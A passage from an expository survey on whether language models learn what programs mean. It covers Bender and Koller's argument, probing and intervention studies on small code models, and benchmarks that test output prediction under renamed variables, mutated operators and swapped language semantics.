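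For example, a made-up language for steering a robot might have the commands `left`, `right` and `forward`. Swapping the meanings of `left` and `right` turns every path into its mirror image. If programmers have no preference for either side, their programs will have the same statistics under both meanings, and a learner who sees only the programs cannot tell which is correct.

Ordinary code is less symmetrical. Programmers probably write `i + 1` more often than `i - 1`, they choose names like `total` and `count`, and they add comments describing what functions do. The way an operation is used can therefore narrow down what it might mean, even without inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accept a version of this, saying that language models learn a reflection of meaning in form, which is useful but incomplete.

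They illustrate the difference with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. After listening for long enough, it can predict one islander's replies well enough to take that person's place in small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with praise that worked before, because it has no idea what a coconut is. The small models showed a similar fluency in TypeScript, writing code that nearly always compiled but was often wrong.

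The most important objection for code models is that GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. But they say its human developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and it would then be learning from more than form. Their argument is therefore strongest for an artificial collection of code with all the tests removed. For the code that models are actually trained on, it matters how much can be learned from tests, and whether a model trained only to predict the next token can learn this without being specially equipped to.

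### What an assertion gives away

Consider three lines of Python:

```
x = 3
y = x + 2
assert y == 5
```

The `assert` statement stops the program with an error if the comparison is false. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so a reader can infer that `y` and `5` have the same value at that point. Suppose a learner knows the numerals and that `=` stores a value, but doesn't know what `+` does. If `+` meant multiplication, `y` would be 6. Subtraction would give 1, and picking the larger number would give 3. Of these four candidates, only addition gives 5.

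The learner might have learned less from a different assertion. With `x = 2` on the first line and `assert y == 4` on the last, multiplication would also fit, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. A learner needs assertions that vary enough to distinguish the candidate meanings. A real learner would also have to work out `=`, `==` and the numerals at the same time.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a perfect learner could get from such evidence. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. In place of a fixed collection of code, they give the learner an oracle, a source of true answers that it can consult whenever it likes:

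ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

In the context of the three-line program, the oracle returns 1 for `y` and `5`, and 0 for `y` and `6`. The oracle gives a learner far more information than a collection of code does, because a learner reading code can't choose the questions and will rarely see a false equality. If assertions are not enough for a learner with the oracle, they can't be enough for one that only reads other people's assertions.

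Merrill and colleagues then define the learner's goal, which they call emulation. One procedure turns each expression into a representation, using any finite number of queries to the oracle. A second procedure takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. The second procedure can't consult the oracle, so the representations must already contain all the information it needs about the expressions' values.

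Assertions are enough for languages with a property called strong transparency, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it is legal. Arithmetic on plain numbers is one example, since `2 + 6` is 8 wherever it appears. In the proof, the learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. To represent an expression, it uses the oracle to check whether each string in turn equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. Both `2 + 2` and `4` match `4` first, so they get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. This procedure would take far too long on real code, but it proves that emulation is possible.

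The three-line program is not strongly transparent. Its `y` is 5, but would be 6 if the first line were `x = 4`. Once a language has variables, the recipe no longer works, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages for which no other recipe works either. Each language is like Python with an extra constant, `M`, whose value is a whole number in some of the languages and infinity in another. The programs look roughly like this:

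```
def leq(): return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

The number compared with `M` varies from program to program, and the learner must tell in which programs `leq()` equals `True`. Suppose `M` is infinite, and the learner has asked about every number up to 1000 and been told "equal" each time. The oracle would have given the same answers if `M` were 1001, so the learner forms the same representations in both languages. But `1001 < M` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1001, so the learner must be wrong in one of the two languages. If it asks more questions, the same problem occurs at a larger number.

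The proof depends on `M` being secret. Merrill and colleagues compare its value to a cryptographic key and note that a learner who knew it could emulate the language easily. They add that if the numbers in the programs have an upper limit, the learner can find `M` by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Their definition of emulation allows no mistakes in any context, a standard that human programmers don't meet either. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that assertions are always enough, but it gives little indication of how much of ordinary Python a model could learn from ordinary tests.

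### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, set out to refute the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict the next token of program text does not model what programs do. They trained a model from scratch on a small programming language so that they could control all of its training data.

The language is a reduced version of Karel, which Stanford University uses to teach beginners. A robot stands on an 8-by-8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. It has five operations: `move` takes it one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` rotate it, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` change the number of markers on its square. The reduced version has no loops or conditionals, so each program is a list of operations.

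They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but not the intermediate grids that show where the robot was after each operation. The model had 350 million parameters and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, or almost six passes through the data.

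In each test, Jin and Rinard gave the model five new pairs of grids and had it write a program, allowing only tokens that belong in programs. They counted the program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program in 92.4% of 10,000 tests.

The model improved in stages. For the first half of training, it got about 10% right and repeated itself a great deal. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` operations for every test. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed about the same while accuracy rose above 90%. The model thus learned what programs look like well before it learned to write correct ones. Its correct programs also became shorter on average than the ones the researchers had used to make the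 grids, so they weren't close copies of the training programs.

Jin and Rinard then looked for the missing intermediate states inside the model. As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact from a hidden state. They trained probes to predict which way the robot was facing, where it was relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They combined the three accuracies by taking the cube root of their product.

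A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, while probes with one or two hidden layers can do more computation of their own. At the end of training, the combined accuracies were 63.2% for the linear probe, 79.1% for the probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for the probe with two. In the second half of training, these accuracies rose closely with the share of correct programs. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on about ten snapshots of a single training run, and two quantities that both improve with training will correlate whatever the reason.

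A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information the probe can extract, but not how the information got there. The model might, for example, have remembered states from its training data. To guard against this, Jin and Rinard left out programs with fewer than six operations, so the model never saw the result of the first one to five operations of any program. The probes still worked at those depths. The linear probe got the robot's position right 85.0% of the time after one operation and 60.1% after five, as one would expect if small errors build up. Its accuracy on direction rose from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, where the training data did contain results, so the model probably remembered some states and worked out others.

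Even if the hidden state held only the starting grid and a list of the operations so far, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Karel from its own training and calculate the robot's position itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard re-ran the programs that the model had written with different meanings for the operations, which produced new intermediate states. They then trained new probes to predict these states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of operations, the new rules should be as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

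In one version they swapped left and right. In the other they scrambled the meanings, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left, for example. Suppose a robot faces north and runs `turnRight` and then `move`. Normally it ends up one square to the east. With left and right swapped it ends up one square to the west, and with the scrambled meanings it ends up one square to the north, facing west. The combined accuracies at the end of training, in percent, were:

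| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Scrambled meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which suggests that the hidden states contained more than a list of operations. Both gaps were smallest for the strongest probe, probably because it was better able to convert one set of states into another. Swapping left and right also made only a small difference, since the new path is a mirror image of the old one unless an obstacle interferes.

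A possible flaw in the scrambled version is that four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the original, which may make the robot's direction harder to predict. If that fully explained the gap, the gap should have been present throughout training. Jin and Rinard found that it was around zero in the middle of training and grew as the model learned to write correct programs.

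Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two operations ahead. The strongest probe got 79.2% at one operation and 77.3% at two. Someone who knew the current state perfectly and guessed that it wouldn't change would get 83.9% and 75.6%, so the probe beat this guess only at two operations, and narrowly. Jin and Rinard take the probe results as a sign that the model encodes what it is going to write, but the results support this only weakly.

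Another experiment is closer to the Java test. The researchers blanked out the final grids and fed the model a program one operation at a time, so it was processing a program it had not generated, without access to the result. The model's training had included nothing like this. The strongest probe could still recover the robot's state after the operations given so far with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the scrambled meanings. Swapping left and right made almost no difference here.

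Jin and Rinard's result counts against Bender and Koller's view that a learner needs special equipment to use examples of what programs do, because a standard network with a standard training objective learned to connect the grids to the programs. It doesn't contradict their claim about bare source code, since every program in the training data came with five such examples. One could reply that Jin and Rinard helped the model by always presenting the examples in the same format, directly before the program they described. Real code is much messier, and its tests are often in a different file. Training on execution traces, which list a program's states step by step, would supply even more of the information that bare source code leaves out.

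### Following a value through a network

Jin and Rinard changed the rules of Karel, which helped to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. But they did not change anything inside the model, so their results leave open whether it used the information that the probes found. Testing this would require altering that information and checking whether the output changes.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a network that had learned to look up the values of variables. Its programs had 17 lines, of which the last asked for the value of a variable. Here is a shorter one:

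```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, which takes three steps to find, from `z` to `q` to `b` to 8. The programs required between one and four steps and contained other chains of assignments as distractions. The network, which trained on 450,000 programs, was a transformer with 37.8 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use this design.

At first the network learned only that the answer should be a number, which gave it about 12% accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network began using a shortcut. It often answered with the number on the first or second line, because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose again, eventually passing 99.9% for chains of every length.

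To find out how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. In this method, researchers run the network on two programs, such as the one above and a version that begins with `b = 3`, and save the hidden states from the second run. They then run the network on the first program again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, the replaced state was carrying the value and the rest of the network was using it. A probe can't establish this because it only reads the hidden state and doesn't affect the network's answer.

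Repeating the replacement at every layer and token showed where the value went. It moved along the chain, from the `8` to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the query. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, moved it at each step. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation rather than learning a separate one for each step.

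The researchers also identified which parts of the hidden states held numbers and which held variable names. Swapping only the parts for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the parts for names did so 87.08% of the time. The network had learned to use its hidden states as a memory with addresses, although it had no such memory built in.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn to track variables, and some of the findings also fit the mixture account. When the answer was on the first line, the fully trained network still used its old shortcut and copied that number directly to the end. It used the general method only where the shortcut would have failed, which the 99.9% accuracy doesn't show. The network also appeared to track only what it needed to answer the query, rather than the full state of the program. In chains of four steps, the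 map no longer showed the value after the second step, so it doesn't fully explain how the network solved the longest chains.

### From small networks to large models

If a transformer with 37.8 million parameters can learn to follow variables, nothing in the design prevents a larger one from doing so. But training a small network on hundreds of thousands of examples of one task strongly favors a dedicated method for that task. A large model sees the same task scattered among many others, with less pressure to get any one of them exactly right, so it may have learned a rougher method.

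Some of the evidence on variable binding carries over. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Davies and others, who traced the retrieval of variables' values in several arithmetic tasks to nine attention heads and one other component of LLaMA-13B, a general language model. They also cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found that sufficiently large models in two families attach matching labels to things and their attributes. The labels still worked when Feng and Steinhardt moved them between tasks.

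Several research groups have found that small networks trained only on a special kind of addition learn an exact algorithm for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar algorithm in four general language models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and instead found a large collection of rough rules.

They gave the models problems such as `226 - 68 =` to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Using interventions like Wu's, they found that a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The answer then emerged in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. When the researchers kept only the important components and replaced the activity of the others with averages, the model's support for the right answers stayed at 96% of its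 normal level. Consistent with this, probes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the single numbers computed inside those blocks. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these.

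No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third rule, favouring results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, picks out 158, which is correct. The model never borrows a ten, as a child would with pencil and paper, and it doesn't need to have memorised the answer.

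To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers switched them off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem hurt accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. This comparison matters because removing almost any part of a network can make it perform worse.

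The rules also help to explain the models' mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had slightly more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for the ones it got right, but in total those neurons supported the correct answer a little less. In Pythia, another of the models, the rules already accounted for most of the accuracy at the earliest stage of training the researchers examined. They saw no sign that an exact method was developing to replace the rules as training continued.

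Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves and may have imposed human ideas on the network. Their models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas a model that reads one digit at a time might learn the method children learn. A reasoning model can also write out the digits and work through them in order, but the study didn't test this.

These results suggest that a model could handle different parts of the same program in different ways. Given `a = 226`, `b = 68` and `print(a - b)`, it might match each variable to its value exactly and then subtract by rules of thumb. The question of whether a model represents what programs do may therefore have no single answer, even for a three-line program. The mixture account would predict this, although the evidence on matching variables and the evidence on subtracting come from different models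 and tasks.

### Signals of correct code

Judging whether a whole program is correct takes much more than following one value or one subtraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for signs of correctness in the hidden states of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call these patterns directions and hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable.

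The study selected one set of directions for predicting whether code was correct and another for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. The predictive directions reliably identified incorrect code. Steering had a statistically significant effect in correcting some errors, but it also broke some correct code. Constant steering had a corruption rate of 14.66%, so the study recommends steering only when the predictive directions indicate an error. Directions found in base models kept working after instruction training, which suggests that models learn these signals during next-token training and retain them.

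Researchers disagree about how far to trust sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which is not about code, says that early enthusiasm faded as doubts grew about their reliability. It reports that their directions can affect a model's output surprisingly strongly if researchers label them by a better method than the usual one. Some disappointing results may therefore have come from poor labels.

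Even a reliable warning signal might have little to do with what a program does. Models make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems, so a direction that predicts errors could be responding to unfamiliarity. Steering fixes some programs, which shows that the steering directions affect the code but not what they represent. A better test would use pairs of programs that look equally familiar but behave differently, like the two versions of the shift register, which contain the same four assignments in opposite orders.

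## Predicting what a program does when familiar cues are changed

Researchers can compare programs that look alike but behave differently without examining a network's hidden states. They ask a model what a program returns for a given input, without letting it run the code, and then ask again after changing something. This task goes by the name of output prediction. Here is an ordinary function to try it on:

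```
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for n in nums:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list `[4, 9, 2]`, the program returns 9. A model can get 9 by following the loop, by guessing from the name `largest`, or by remembering this exact question.

Changing the question helps to separate these possibilities. Giving the function and its variables irrelevant names removes the hint but leaves the answer at 9. A new input, such as `[4, 1, 2]`, makes a remembered answer useless, though a model that recognises the function can still answer 4 without following the loop. For the original input, changing `>` to `<` makes the function return the smallest number, 2, while its name and nearly all of its text still suggest 9. A researcher can also leave the program unchanged and alter the language, by telling the model that `>` now means "less than", which again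 makes the answer 2.

Changing a cue may make the program harder, so a wrong answer after the change doesn't prove that the model was relying on that cue. A good experiment keeps the difficulty about the same or measures it separately.

### Changing one operator

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made one small change to each of 112 common list functions, such as sorting and binary search, that GPT-4o had written for them. For example, they changed `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=` or 1 to 0. They kept only changes that altered the output without causing an error. When several changes qualified, they chose the one whose executed lines most closely matched the original's, so that the two versions would be about equally hard.

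They tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. Besides accuracy, they measured reversion, giving the original program's output for the changed program. A model that answers 9 for the `<` version of `largest` has reverted. An ordinary slip could produce any number, so frequent reversion is fairly specific evidence that the model was answering from the familiar program. When they counted reversions, they left out programs that return true or false, because any wrong answer to those would look like a reversion.

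DeepSeek-Coder 33B, released in November 2023, was right 91.7% of the time on the original programs and 37.3% on the changed ones. It reverted in 54.0% of its answers. GPT-4o got all of the original programs and 80.1% of the changed ones right, and it reverted 16.0% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 100% on the originals and 99.9% on the changed programs, and it never reverted.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the changes themselves made programs harder by repeating the experiment on 100 programs generated at random from a small list-processing language. Nobody would write such programs for a purpose, so the originals were no more familiar than the changed versions. Every model did about equally well on both. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, for example, scored 45.8% on the originals and 45.5% on the changed versions, and o3-mini scored 98.7% and 98.5%. The small changes therefore hurt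 the older model only when the original was familiar, as we would expect if it were matching patterns.

The researchers also showed each model both versions of a program and asked it to predict the output of whichever one it was more confident about, without mentioning that one was a changed copy. On the common functions, o3-mini picked the original 97.4% of the time, even though it could predict both almost perfectly. On the random programs, it chose each version about equally often. The newer model evidently still favoured familiar code, but its accuracy no longer depended on familiarity.

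Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier models behaved as if they were matching patterns, while later ones generalised. Their results support this for short programs with short inputs. The older models also wrote out steps before answering, so writing out steps doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### New inputs and new names

Spiess and colleagues tested more recent models on CRUXEval, a public set of 800 short Python functions generated by Code Llama. Under the standard prompt, the model receives a function and an unfinished assertion, such as `assert f(17) == ??`, and must complete the assertion without adding any extra information. The researchers altered the inputs according to their type and kept the 684 functions for which they found ten new inputs that ran without error.

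Separate experiments changed the code itself by replacing the variable names or rearranging the program, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that never run. The new names came from popular Python projects and so were ordinary words with no connection to the function. The table gives results in percent for three commercial models and for the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

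| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | New names | Rearranged code | Programs right on every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | 75.75 | 76.40 | 56.14 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | 93.88 | 87.92 | 82.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | 98.37 | 95.79 | 97.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with R1 training | 64.91 | 62.91 | 61.25 | 61.66 | 29.68 |

Most models' scores fell only slightly when the inputs changed, including those of the small open models. The exception was GPT-5.2, which lost almost 20 points on new inputs and about 23 when the code changed. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 95% throughout, so the changed questions were not inherently too hard for a language model.

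One explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorized some of the published answers. The main evidence comes from another experiment in the study, in which the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt. The new prompt told the model to keep track of types and to consider whether the code would raise an exception, Python's term for an error that stops a program. GPT-5.2's score on the original published inputs fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, leaving it almost no higher than the 75.98% it scored on the new inputs.

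GPT-5.2 therefore scored between 76% and 80% whenever the inputs, the code or the prompt differed from the published version. This is what one would expect if it could work out roughly three quarters of the answers and the familiar prompt helped it recall most of the rest, but the study did not test this explanation. The reworded prompt also caused some new mistakes, with GPT-5.2 predicting exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. That seems too few to account for a drop of 23 points. Testing the model on new, unpublished functions of the same kind would help settle the question.

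Differences in how much the models reasoned before answering may also have affected the results. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings. OpenAI lets developers choose how much GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers, including not at all, and the study does not report what the default was or how much reasoning each model did. If GPT-5.2 answered immediately while the others reasoned first, the study partly compared two ways of using a model. That could explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, beat it by 17 points on new inputs. It would also be consistent with recall, because remembering an answer helps a model more when it cannot work one out first.

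Spiess and colleagues hypothesize instead that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression made it less sensitive to small changes. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse on the original programs and inputs when only the prompt changed.

The last column of the table gives the percentage of programs for which a model got every output right. For GPT-5.2 it was 56.14%, which the researchers find worrying because a model that understood a program should be right about all of its inputs. But if each answer on a new input had an independent 79.6% chance of being right, GPT-5.2 would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the programs (0.796¹⁰), far fewer than it did.

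Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain programs. On the 44% of programs where it made at least one mistake, it was right on a little over half of the new inputs. This fits the mixture account, but it could also be because some functions are easy whatever the input. For example, a model could easily give ten right answers for a function that returns its input unchanged.

The prompt mattered even more for the 834 altered inputs that caused an exception. With the standard prompt, which asks for a value and never mentions exceptions, GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 14.77% of the time. Adding an instruction about exceptions and one example raised its accuracy to 80.58% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 48.56% to 98.20%.

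The interpretation of a drop in performance also depends on the new names chosen. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, replaced names with random strings and tested six models of at most 8 billion parameters. In one contest program, changing the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq` made two models fail. Both had previously reached the right answer, one of them after a hint that its first attempt was wrong. A random string usually splits into several tokens, so a model has more to copy correctly each time the variable appears. Some of the drop may therefore come from the awkward new name rather than the loss of the old name's meaning. Across the study, edits that preserved a program's behaviour changed the models' predictions by up to 37%.

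### When plus means minus

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of a programming language. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a reduced version of C with integer variables, conditionals and `while` loops. The prompt contains the program and the language's complete rules, and the model has to give the final value of every variable.

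Most of the rules describe a single small action. To evaluate `total + n`, one rule replaces `total` with its value, another replaces `n` with its value, and a third replaces v₁ + v₂ with v₃, where v₃ is the sum of v₁ and v₂. In the altered language, v₃ is v₁ minus v₂. The researchers also swapped multiplication with division, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or", but left the assignment sign unchanged.

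Here is a small program to run under the altered rules:

```
int n;
int total;
n = 1;
total = 10;
while (n > 4) {
    total = (total + n);
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

The condition `n > 4` now means that `n` is less than 4, so the loop starts. Inside it, `+` subtracts and `-` adds.

| What the condition checks | New `total` | New `n` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 is less than 4, so the loop runs | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
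| 2 is less than 4, so the loop runs | 9 − 2 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 is less than 4, so the loop runs | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 4 is not less than 4, so the loop stops | 4 | 4 |

Both variables end at 4 under the new rules. Under the usual rules, the loop never starts because 1 is not greater than 4, so `total` stays at 10 and `n` stays at 1. Applying only some of the new rules also gives the wrong answer. For example, with the new meaning of `>` but the old meaning of `-`, `n` keeps falling and the loop never ends.

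A model could score low on such programs because the usual meanings interfere or because it can't follow written rules at all. To tell these apart, Thimmaiah and colleagues made another version of the language that replaces the operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script. The model must still look up what each symbol does, but the symbols have no usual meaning to interfere. The table gives the percentage of 162 human-written programs for which a model got every variable right. The programs have a median length of 19 lines, and their variables have random names.

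| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings | Swapped meanings, K rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

QwQ 32B did far worse with swapped meanings than with symbols it had hardly ever seen. If its only problem were following new rules, the unfamiliar symbols should have been at least as hard, so the comparison is good evidence that what it had learned about `+` and `<` interfered. People would probably make some of the same mistakes, since it takes effort to read a plus sign as a minus. Most of the models could match each formal rule to its English description, so the notation was not the main obstacle.

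Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%, which a model answering from the look of the code could not have done. Its answers changed correctly when the rules changed, even though the symbols' usual meanings would have given different answers. This counts as reasoning by the definition used here, at least on short programs.

For the other models, the result depends on the notation as well as on the model. The last column gives scores with K semantics, a second way of defining the same language, which has 36 rules instead of 78 because each one covers a larger step. QwQ 32B scored 71% with these rules, ten times its score with the small steps, while o3-mini did worse. QwQ 32B could evidently override its habits with the larger steps but mostly not with the small ones, so neither score measures a fixed ability to follow new rules. All the models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do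 better.

### Longer programs and complete traces

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested the models on programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, usually to find compiler bugs. The programs had a median length of 794 lines and contained deeply nested loops and conditionals. With the usual meanings and the small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% of them right, GPT-5-mini 55% and QwQ 32B 15%. With swapped meanings, the scores fell to 39%, 17% and 0%.

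A program counts as wrong if the model gets even one variable wrong, and one of the published examples has 47 variables. When the researchers counted variables separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro got an average of 95% right in each program with the usual meanings and 71% with swapped ones, so it was still applying the new rules correctly through much of each program. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 84% and 33%.

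The number of steps a program runs for does not explain why these programs were so hard. Another set, which a model had translated from C++ contest solutions, had a median of 106 lines but ran for about as many steps as the fuzzer's programs (180 compared with 190). Without written rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 91% of the translated programs and 73% of the fuzzer's, GPT-5-mini on 94% and 57%, and QwQ 32B on 82% and 16%.

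In a long program, a model has to find the lines that matter and work out what they do. It might be able to copy line 312 exactly when asked and still fail to account for that line's effect on a variable. Scoring only the final values doesn't show whether the model failed to find the line or failed to apply it. The fuzzer's programs are also difficult for reasons other than length, since they contain stranger expressions and more dependencies between variables than the contest programs.

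In a harder task, models must produce the complete trace, which lists every rule the program uses, in order, with the value of every variable after each one. Even on the short human-written programs, the best score was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with swapped meanings, compared with its 32% with the usual ones. GPT-5-mini scored between 14% and 20% across the versions, and seven of the eleven models never produced a complete trace.

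Gemini 2.5 Pro got the final values right on nearly every program but the full trace right on only about a third of them. Small errors add up over a trace. The median program takes 20 steps, and a model with a 94.5% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, would complete a 20-step trace correctly only 32% of the time.

Many of the steps are also bookkeeping. For example, one rule turns `while` into an internal loop command, and another records that the left side of a comparison is about to change. A model that omits one of these steps gets no credit for the trace, even if it has every variable right. The low scores therefore show that the models rarely reproduced the prescribed procedure exactly, but the models may still have had correct intermediate values.

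### What one pass through a network can compute

There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long computations. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer program adds tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers for the sequential steps that running a program often requires.

Suppose a program holds five values in five variables and swaps two of them on each line:

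```
a, b = b, a
c, e = e, c
b, c = c, b
```

The five values can be in 120 different orders. A reader can find the final value of `a` by applying the swaps one at a time and remembering the current order. A network could use fewer rounds by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would then take about ten rounds instead of a thousand. But longer programs still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

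*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2024) examines this limit. A transformer that has to answer immediately and stores its internal numbers with limited precision can't solve some simple step-by-step problems for inputs of every length. These include simulating some machines with a finite number of states, such as one that keeps track of the 120 orders. The result depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory, which rule out a cleverer method that would need only a fixed number of rounds.

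Written steps remove the limit, because a model that writes down the order after each swap needs only the latest order and the next line, however long the program is. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer, with a slight change to the standard design, can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. Logarithmic growth adds very little. With polynomial growth, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

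These proofs show what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. They also have little bearing on short programs. Most of the functions in CRUXEval are probably small enough that a network with dozens of layers could, in principle, handle them in one pass. If GPT-5.2 did answer immediately, the theorem doesn't explain its mistakes.

Writing out their reasoning helps models a great deal, even on short programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked four models to answer directly, then to explain their reasoning before answering. On the human-written programs, with no rules in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 32% to 75%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 50% to 81%, and GPT-4o-mini from 31% to 68%. The weights were the same both times, so the improvement must have come from the text the models wrote. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison between a base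 model and a reasoning model, because the reasoning model has also had more training.

Spiess and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as a program makes more decisions. A loop with one simple `if` makes two decisions per iteration, one about whether to continue and one about whether the `if` condition is true. Accuracy pooled over 14 models was 58.54% for runs with at most one decision and 33.65% for runs with more than 27. This fits the idea that models lose track over long computations, but the overall relationship was weak. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy tended to rise with more decisions, and the researchers don't explain why.

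### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The steps could improve accuracy without following the right rules. When Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of the operators, asking for an explanation no longer helped. With the small-step rules, Llama 3.3 70B scored 5% when it answered directly and 2% when it wrote an explanation first. With unfamiliar symbols, explaining first raised its score from 12% to 48%.

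Most likely, the written steps carried out a computation, but with the usual meaning of `+`. A model that starts by writing "10 + 1 = 11" can do every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer. The older models that Yang and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, even though they wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the familiar program's answer for more than half of the changed programs, and for 77% of those around 15 lines long.

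A model's reasoning steps can also be wrong when its answer is right. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had models predict the outputs of 479 contest programs and explain their predictions, and human experts judged the explanations. Llama 3.2 3B predicted 41.13% of the outputs correctly, but its reasoning was flawed in 60.90% of those cases. Reasoning was flawed in 49.67% of Mistral 7B's correct predictions and 12.79% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's.

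Retries explain part of this. When a prediction was wrong, the researchers told the model so and let it try again, up to five times. Some outputs have few plausible values, so a model that guesses repeatedly has a good chance of getting the right one. But Mistral had only one attempt at each program, so retries can't explain its result.

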